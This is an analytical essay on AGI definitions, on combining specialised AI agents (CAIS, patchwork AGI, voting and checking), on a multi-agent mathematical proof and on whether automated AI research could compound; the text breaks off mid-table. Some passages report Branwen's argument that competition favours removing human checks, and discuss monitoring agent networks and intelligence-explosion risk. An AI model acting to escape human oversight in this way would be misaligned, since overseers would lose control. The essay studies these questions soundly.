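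Marcus also pointed to Huang's financial interest. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that Huang promised in his post that 400,000 more Nvidia chips would come online next. This is a reason for caution but doesn't make the claim false. The missing definition is the more serious problem, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found the same gap in Brockman's statement.

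Six months earlier, Huang had accepted a definition of general intelligence as the ability to start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could do this, and Huang answered that it already could, adding that the company would not have to keep that value, according to Fortune (2026). An AI might pass this test with a narrow product and some luck, while nearly all well-educated adults would fail it.

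Marcus has not been entirely consistent in his own standard either. He is a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, but Forrester notes that in this dispute Marcus relied instead on a list of ten achievements he drew up with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. The list includes mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester complains that several of the ten are closer to superintelligence, which seems right for the screenplay at least.

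The best evidence about Astra came from ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With that software, it also took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. So Astra's ability to learn a new game depends heavily on whether "Astra" includes the software around it. ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, partly because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

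Others hold that AGI arrived years ago. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that such models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had trained them to do.

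The table applies these definitions to GPT-6 Astra. The verdicts are judgements, since most of the definitions have no official test.

| Definition | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: general at any level | Passes | So did models from 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues: Emerging AGI | Passes | Matches unskilled people across a wide range of tasks |
| Forrester: "competent" AGI | Passes, according to Forrester | The standard is effective work in one domain under close supervision |
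| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Arguable | Nobody has agreed on the list of tasks |
| ARC Prize: learns any skill as efficiently as people | Not shown | Strong evidence, but from one kind of game |
| Fridman: a $1 billion company | Not shown | No such company exists yet |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably fails | Much paid work is physical, and even the best public models often fail at day-long tasks |
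| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% | Probably fails | Lasting memory still depends on notes |
| Marcus and Brundage: ten achievements | Probably fails | The list includes exceptional creative work |
| TED-AI | Fails | Outstanding in mathematics, but not better than top experts almost everywhere |
| HLMI and full automation of labour | Fails | Some tasks remain, and price counts |
| Cotra: self-sufficient AI population | Fails | People still build and maintain the chips and power plants |

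Price can matter even when a model outperforms people. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

### Is "human level" the right yardstick?

The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". This objection is stronger when a system's abilities are uneven. If a system is already superhuman at mathematics when its memory is close to zero, it will be far beyond people at mathematics by the time its memory reaches the human level. The first system to meet a demanding definition would therefore be much better than people at many things, and there might never be a moment when AI is "as intelligent as a human".

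Human tests may also measure something different in a machine. A person who can pass a law exam can usually remember a client's name the next day, so examiners don't need to check. An AI model can pass the same exam without being able to retain the name at all. The ten categories came from patterns in human scores, and models' abilities might group differently.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nothing else to measure against. They also test the simple abilities that an exam for people would take for granted. A more practical defence is that employers designed today's jobs for people, so a system that takes over a loan officer's job unchanged has to do whatever the officer does, including the parts nobody wrote down. This defence holds for jobs that stay the same, but it fails when an organisation redesigns the job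 to suit the machine, as Upstart did with personal loans.

### Narrow, general or something else

A broad but uneven model could count as narrow, as general or as a third kind of system, and the choice affects both routes.

If such a model is classed as narrow because it has gaps, then every decision it takes over counts as evidence for the accumulation route, even if it lacks only one ability. That label alone makes the accumulation route almost certain to come first. If the model is general, as Agüera y Arcas holds, then general intelligence had arrived by 2023 but was not enough to produce competent, open-ended decision-making. Forecasts would then need to predict how good and how reliable the models will become.

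It is more useful to treat these models as a third kind, broad but uneven, and to ask which abilities a particular decision requires. Suppose that approving a business loan requires at least 7 points out of 10 in each of four abilities (general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning) and nothing else. GPT-5 scores 9, 10, 10 and 7, so it would qualify despite its total of 57%. Now suppose that guiding the borrower through a year of financial trouble also requires 5 points for memory storage. Unless a database could store the information instead, GPT-5 would fail, and so would a model that scored 90% in total but 0 for memory storage.

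The thresholds in this example are invented, and nobody has measured real decisions in these units. But the example shows why an AGI date can be too early or too late as a forecast of autonomous decision-making. Machines could take over a decision well before AGI if it needs only abilities that models already have. But some decisions might need far greater reliability than people have, such as those involved in flying an airliner without a pilot, and a system could match a well-educated adult in everything and still not be good enough to make them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that strategically important systems could arrive before or after AGI, and their examples include AI that can design and carry out cyberattacks on power grids.

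## Whether specialised systems can be combined into a capable decision-maker

A bank with no single system that can handle a $2 million business loan might assemble one from parts. One program could read the company's accounts, another could estimate the risk of default, a third could value the buildings that the company offers as security, and a fourth could draft the terms. The argument that such combinations will be enough for difficult decisions has four premises:

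1. Complex decisions divide into bounded tasks, each with a definite input and output.
2. Developers can automate each task separately.
3. Coordinating the parts is cheap.
4. The whole then decides competently, although no part of it is general.

Premise 4 is almost the conclusion itself, but it can fail even when the other three hold, because small errors in the parts can add up to a bad decision. Decisions about small personal loans seem to satisfy all four premises, and the dispute is about open-ended decisions.

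### Comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made the fullest early case that a collection of services, each performing a bounded task, could become as capable as a single agent that improves itself until it can do everything. Most writing about very advanced AI at the time assumed such an agent.

Drexler starts from the hypothesis that AI will gradually automate all human tasks. AI research and development consists of human tasks, so AI will gradually automate that too. A customer who needs a new ability can then order it from development services, which interpret the request, ask for clarification, propose a design, build and test the product, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Because Drexler assumes that this automation will happen, the argument is mostly about what form very capable AI will take,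 and much less about when it will arrive.

On this account, no single product has to be general. A translation service may need wide knowledge of the world to translate well, but it doesn't need the ability to design aircraft or to build other AI systems. Its developer can also test it thoroughly before release, because it stays the same afterwards. The generality lies in the process that produces new services. Drexler put this in one line of *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of workshop slides: "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". (CAIS is short for comprehensive AI services.)

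Each request still has to reach the right service. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services as lists of numbers, or vectors, so that similar ones lie close together. Suppose two numbers describe each task or service, the first for how much it concerns accounting and the second for how much it concerns law. A question about the tax treatment of a lease is (0.6, 0.8), a bookkeeping service is (1, 0) and a tax-law service is (0.28, 0.96). For vectors of length 1, multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity score. The bookkeeping service scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60, and the tax-law service scores 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.94, so the question goes to the tax-law service. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, and online shops already match customers to products this way.

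Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers a region of the space of possible tasks. If a request falls into a gap between tiles, it passes to a slower service that uses more resources and trains a new model to fill the gap. If that fails, the request passes to automated AI research.

*Reframing Superintelligence* supports the claim that combined systems could be capable of making strategic decisions, but it does not predict that anyone will give them the authority to do so. Drexler argued that competition gives organisations little incentive to transfer such decisions to AI.

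### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, five Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) updated the idea of combining specialised systems to apply it to AI agents. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent is an AGI. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people can routinely perform.

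A group of specialised agents can produce a financial report, for example, even if none of them could do so alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends, and agent A combines the results into a summary.

The reasons for expecting such networks are mostly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This demand supports many specialised agents. Extra software around a model can also make it better in one field but worse in others. Once there are many specialised agents, developers gain more from improving the software that routes work between them. Common communication standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents find each other and exchange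 work.

Tomašev and colleagues expect the speed of this process to depend on the cost of putting agents to work. If connecting them remains expensive, the network will stay sparse. If standards reduce that cost to nearly zero, the network could grow quickly, and a better orchestrator could make it suddenly more capable. The network might also include people hired for narrow jobs, such as physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as a weaker form of patchwork AGI, as long as machines set the objectives and coordinated the work.

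The technical part of this case has weakened since the paper came out. According to the paper, most models could then manage only software tasks that take people less than three hours. The best public models now handle much longer ones, and a single general-purpose model with a search tool and a way to run code could probably write the financial report alone. The economic part still holds, because a cheaper specialised system can be worth using even when a general model could do the job.

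### Premise 1: complex decisions divide into bounded tasks

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler over several months, objected in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many complex tasks are hard to split up. His example was writing that essay, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. Ngo formed this impression from conversations, reading and background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to say which service would hold that impression, or how it would reach a separate essay-writing service.

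*Reframing Superintelligence* answers that large organisations already achieve more than any individual by dividing the work, and that this succeeds because knowledge comes in clusters. A chemical company's chemists and accountants, for example, need to know little about each other's jobs. Drexler also points to a neural network for translation that learned to send different fragments of a sentence to different internal "experts". But this example supports Ngo's view at least as much, because the training process found that division without instruction, and Ngo's objection is that people are not clever enough to specify the best divisions in advance.

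Experiments suggest that combining AI agents improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools, instructions and amount of computing. Some teams had a central coordinator, some let members talk directly, some did both, and some pooled the results of agents working separately. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step limits what can come next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute this to dividing a fixed computing budget, which left each agent with too little for reasoning, so a bigger budget might reduce the loss.

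Lending to a business probably involves both kinds of work. Reading the accounts and valuing the buildings are separate jobs, but guiding a struggling borrower through a year of renegotiation is more like the planning game, because each concession changes what the bank can do next.

### Premise 2: developers can automate each task separately

Even if a decision divides neatly into tasks, automating each one separately may be wasteful. Ngo points out that people use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Programs for reading accounts, reviewing contracts and writing to borrowers would all have to understand language, so building that ability once would be more efficient. A shared system that could also pick up new tasks quickly, without retraining, would be better still, and it would resemble an AGI more than a service.

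Events since 2019 have mostly supported Ngo's view. Many "specialised" agents are now copies of one general-purpose model with different instructions and tools. A supporter of the accumulation route can accept this but must then change premise 4. It is now doubtful that no part is general, so the premise has to be that no part is general *enough* to make the decision alone.

A related objection concerns whether the parts should be tools or agents. A tool only gives answers and leaves a person to act on them, as when a map program suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent acts for itself. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools on both intelligence and price. An agent can choose which data to learn from, decide how long to work on a problem, run an experiment or look something up, all of which improves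 its answers. It can also always choose only to answer, so in principle it can do at least as well as any tool. Branwen adds that this holds only if the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

Branwen's argument is persuasive against its target, a plan to keep AI safe by never letting it act. It is much weaker against the accumulation route, because a specialised system can act on its own, as Knight Capital's trading program did. Drexler's services also include task-focused agents.

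### Premise 3: coordinating the parts is cheap

When a job is divided among several agents, they have to communicate. A single agent can work from its whole history, but agents in a team rely on messages that summarise what the others found and leave out some of the detail. The number of pairs that could communicate also grows faster than the team. With *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents form 45 and 100 form 4,950. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the efficiency of collaborating agents, measured by the amount of text they processed, did not scale in proportion to their number. Unstructured communication increased the overhead, and imposing a structure helped to control it.

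If every message among 100 agents goes through one of them as coordinator, they need only 99 connections. Tomašev and colleagues argue that software has an advantage over human organisations in this kind of coordination, because agents can exchange information very quickly, may be copies of the same model with no conflicting interests, and can all deal directly with the coordinator instead of going through layers of managers.

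The benefit of a team also depends on how good a single agent is. Kim and colleagues found that once a single agent succeeded on more than 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents tended to make results worse, because the losses from coordination exceeded the remaining room for improvement. If that pattern persists, better models will make teams unnecessary for many of today's tasks, and teams will be useful mainly for tasks at the limit of a single model's ability. The 45% threshold comes from tests of 2025 models on six benchmarks, so it probably won't hold everywhere.

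A person who coordinates specialised systems slows them down. Branwen applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a person's checks take a fraction *f* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*f* times as fast. The limit is twice as fast when checks take half the time, and ten times as fast when they take a tenth. As the machines improve, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, and competitors gain more by removing that person. Branwen says that a trading firm with enough people in the loop to prevent a failure like Knight Capital's would have been too slow to make money.

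The more serious objection is that coordination may itself require general ability. Ngo argues that combining modules to handle an unfamiliar task requires broad understanding of the world, planning skill, and the patience to see a plan through. If so, the coordinator would need the generality that premise 4 excludes from the parts. Drexler replies that the knowledge needed to manage a project overlaps only slightly with the knowledge needed to carry it out, so the coordinator need not know everything its subordinates know. Ngo expected Drexler to add that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. Their disagreement would then be about how well such a system could compete with a unified one.

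Both are right, but about different decisions. For the $7,000 loan, the coordinator was a few lines of ordinary code, because the lender already knew which checks to run and in what order. An open-ended decision also requires working out what the question is, which specialised systems to use and whether their outputs make sense together. Developers currently use a general-purpose model for this. It is broader than any of the specialised systems it coordinates, but by most definitions it is not an AGI.

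There is also a risk that subsystems could develop incompatible goals. Mohammed Gharbawi, who works on financial technology at the Bank of England, writes in a staff blog post, *The gathering swarm*, that critics worry about this, but that human societies manage a comparable problem through shared norms and institutions. The comparison is encouraging about cooperation, but it does not support the claim that none of the parts has to be general, because every member of a human society is generally intelligent. Ant colonies, another of Gharbawi's examples, do consist of simple members, but they deal with a fairly fixed set of problems.

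### Premise 4: the whole decides competently

Suppose a decision takes 100 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and any error spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so a system whose parts are each nearly perfect can still fail most of the time.

The same formula shows why small improvements matter. If the accuracy per step is *p*, the number of steps a system can complete with a success rate *s* is ln *s* ÷ ln *p*. At a 50% success rate, 99% accuracy allows 69 steps and 99.9% accuracy allows 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues from this that gains that look trivial on a short test can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. It also found that real models' accuracy changes over a long task and that they may correct their own mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

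Adding a checker that catches nine errors in ten would cut the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, if the system corrects every error the checker catches. The chance of getting through 100 steps would then rise to 0.999 to the power 100, or about 90%.

This improvement depends on the checker being independent. If the checker is another copy of the same model, it may miss some of the same errors. Suppose it cannot detect 30% of the errors and catches 90% of the rest. The rate of uncaught errors is then 0.01 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 0.37% per step, and the chance of success drops to 69%.

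Voting is another way to reduce errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system called a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, several times and gave it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of any other. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or very long, since these were signs that the model had become confused. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

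With only two candidate answers, the right one wins the vote with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*), where *k* is the required lead. When *p* is 99% and *k* is 3, the error rate is about one in a million. The table compares the methods at 99% accuracy per step.

| Method | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 37% | 0.004% |
| Checker that shares some blind spots | 69% | 2.5% |
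| Checker that catches nine errors in ten | 90% | 37% |
| Voting with a lead of three | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Over the full million moves, a lead of three would succeed only 34% of the time at this accuracy, but a lead of four would succeed 99% of the time. The extra cost is modest, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. (In the experiment, the model made roughly one error in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough.)

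The result supports the combination argument by showing that a system can be far more reliable than its parts, and that the parts can be cheap. By the paper's estimates, the small model saved thousands of dollars compared with more advanced ones. But Meyerson and colleagues gave the system both the strategy and the division into steps, and they say they were testing execution, not insight. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one and errors are mostly unrelated. For the hardest part of an open-ended decision, a model may give the same wrong answer every time, and voting would then make the error look like a consensus.

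Teams of AI agents without good checks can do worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues found that, by their measure, agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central coordinator checked the work before combining it.

Combination therefore works best when checking is quick, easy and independent of the system that did the work. A reliable check catches errors before other parts of the system build on them, and it lets a team benefit from rare successes. If one attempt in 1,000 solves a problem, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one solution, but the team needs a check to tell it from the nearly 3,000 failures. Such checks exist in software and mathematics but mostly not in business lending.

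### Would the combined system be an AGI?

If a network of services can do everything people can, denying that it is an AGI may seem pedantic. On this view, the accumulation route and the general-intelligence route are the same.

Drexler agrees that integrated services which can keep extending their range "constitute" general artificial intelligence, but rejects the assumption that such intelligence must be a single agent. The two routes still differ in timing, because a bank's combined systems need only the abilities that lending requires and could take over lending long before any network covers everything else. This argument is weaker for open-ended decisions, where almost any ability might matter, so a combination that handles them well would have to cover nearly every ability.

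Despite the objections above, Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the claim that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI exists. Ngo expected unified agents to overtake the services later, because the agents' internal structure would be more efficient. Ngo also expected the services to merge. For example, if a chief executive can't improve on one system's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive and may give the combined system a goal as broad as maximising shareholder value.

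A developer can test a single model for AGI before launch, but a network of agents has no release date, and its abilities may grow as its members make new connections. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The largest known demonstration of combined AI work is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize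 Problem* (2026) describes the process:

1. On September 1, researchers launched groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes solutions always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about fluids with no internal friction, in approximately 50 hours.
3. The researchers concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the easier solution.
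4. The researchers encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas and share them between groups.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They averaged one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they did long stretches of work between messages. This probably reduced the overhead of coordination. The project was still expensive, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

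Credit for the result is in dispute. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of the progress he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had made on related problems, and had adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Quanta Magazine explains that both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI.

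The proof shows that thousands of agents can cooperate on an extremely difficult problem. It is much weaker evidence that specialised systems can be combined, because the agents all ran on one general-purpose model, which OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Ngo's later essay *AGIs as collectives* distinguishes a system of specialised services from a collective of similar members, each generally intelligent and able to take on any role. OpenAI's project was closer to the collective, whether or not its model counts as generally intelligent.

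Mathematics also suits this way of working unusually well. A failed approach wastes only computing time, and Lean can verify a successful proof beyond reasonable doubt if people have checked that the formal statement matches the original question. No comparable program can confirm that a bank should rescue a struggling borrower, and the bank can't try 10,000 approaches on the same borrower and keep the best.

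People decided which problems to attempt, when to abandon the others and what information to share, which were the most open-ended choices in the project. Nobody asked the agents to make these choices, so OpenAI's account does not show whether they could have made them equally well.

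## How automating AI research could make narrow gains compound

Improving one specialised ability usually leaves the others unchanged. A bank that installs a better fraud checker catches more fraud, but its program for valuing buildings works as before. Gains compound when an ability speeds up the development of further abilities, so that each improvement makes the next arrive sooner. Programming and AI research are among the few abilities that do this, because AI companies use them to build better AI.

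### Why the process could start narrow and end general

A large part of AI research is writing and running code, and a program can often check the result within minutes. Models are therefore strongest in one of the few fields where their skill can feed back into their own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the company's early years. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, according to Tom's Hardware, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

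A model can be excellent at this work and useless at calming an angry borrower. But AI research produces new models, which don't have to be limited to programming. Drexler's argument about services that build other services had the same structure. The accumulation route might therefore begin with a narrow ability and end in general intelligence, at which point the two routes merge. The first important decisions that machines take over would then be about AI research itself, such as which experiments should get a company's limited computing power.

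### Bottlenecks and weak links

The work that AI does not speed up limits the overall gain. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the total speed-up is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). This is the full form of Amdahl's law, which Branwen applied to people checking machines' work.

Suppose a research project takes ten days, with eight days of programming and two days of deciding what to try. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the programming takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 2.8, so the speed-up is 10 ÷ 2.8, or about 3.6. Even if the programming took no time, the two days of deciding would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 5.

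| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if that share is 10 times as fast | If it is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast at most of the work, extending it to the rest matters more than making it faster. If AI covers 80% of the work and is 10 times as fast, making it 100 times as fast increases the total speed-up by only a third, while extending it to 95% of the work nearly doubles the speed-up.

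Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which both goods and ideas depend on chains of such tasks. They estimate that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation helps mainly because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The tasks that stay with people then hold back growth. For example, software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so in their model an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. The bottleneck formula gives the same result, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.02) is about 1.02.

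The resulting forecasts are very modest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti forecast output about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100, though they label their numbers preliminary. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth speeds up only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

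This argument is good for whole economies, which include nursing and house-building, but less decisive for an AI company, where most work happens on computers and far fewer tasks remain. The share *f* also isn't fixed, because each new model can do some tasks its predecessor could not. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal while national output hardly changes.

### When progress feeds on itself

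The bottleneck formula gives the speedup for only one round of research. Whether the next round will be faster still depends on how quickly research effort grows relative to the difficulty of finding new ideas.

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much a fixed stock of chips can accomplish with it, and let *R* stand for research effort. In a standard model from growth economics, the software's growth rate is

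*k* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. If AI does the research, better software lets the same chips do more of it, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

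The table gives one case on each side, assuming that the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months in both. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before it.

| Doubling of *A* | Months when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 | Months when λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| Tenth | 3.4 | 41.8 |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would mathematically occur in less than eight years, so the software would have to reach some physical limit before then. In the second case, progress never stops, but automation doesn't start a runaway process.

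Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, have tried to work out which case is closer to the truth. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from evidence on past improvements in algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. They consider a software intelligence explosion plausible but not certain. Davidson and Houlden's (2025) follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models how far it would go. The answer depends on how much full automation speeds up research at the start, on the returns to further research (in effect, the ratio of λ to β), and on how far software is from its limits. Both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence. Both also start from AI that can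 do *all* AI research, which no company has yet.

The main objection is that researchers need computing power as well as ideas. Training a model from scratch takes months, and testing an improvement can require expensive experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If research effort *R* combines the two inputs in this way and AI multiplies only the labour, the effective λ in the favourable case falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.55, or 0.33. That is below the β of 0.4, so progress slows down instead of running away.

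Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments whenever *A* doubles, both inputs grow and λ returns to 0.6. Whether this holds depends largely on how often a small experiment predicts what will happen in a large model. That can't be determined from the equations, and companies publish little about it.

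### What researchers say about their own speed

The simplest way to estimate uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a kind of work, is to ask the people who use the AI. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate of 2x for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and that the average estimate for Mythos Preview was 4x.

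Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and used a staff survey as evidence. In May, METR criticised this use of the survey. It thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but based on other evidence. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

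Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold productivity gain from AI very unlikely. For the gain to be that large, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as in programming. Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.6, which Todd takes to mean that overall AI progress is only 1.2 times as fast.

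Counting code avoids relying on self-assessment, but more code isn't necessarily more research. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies an uplift of more than 2 if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree. By the bottleneck formula, programming eight times as fast doubles a researcher's total speed only if programming used to take up at least 57% of the work.

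A controlled experiment provides better evidence than either. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives a trained model further training) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is the gain over an earlier generation of AI, not over working without AI. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, which had an unusually clear measure of success.

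### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An alternative is to measure how fast a company's models improve, which requires a common scale for models tested on different benchmarks. According to Todd, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into a single score.

The index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a steepness of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model 20 points above should score 88%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results at once. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models whose results link their tests.

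Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the two differ, but guesses that Anthropic's includes more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the top end. That would make the AECI more relevant to a feedback loop in AI research, but less representative of AI ability in general.

"Twice as fast" on such an index means twice as many points per year. A point has no natural size, so the claim depends partly on how the index is scaled.

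### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside evidence of compounding. It covers one company, and METR had much better access than outsiders usually get.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR dated each model from when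 most employees could use it, so models that Anthropic never released counted too.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Bot Mutiny lists the estimates from the index.

| Method | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
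|---|---|
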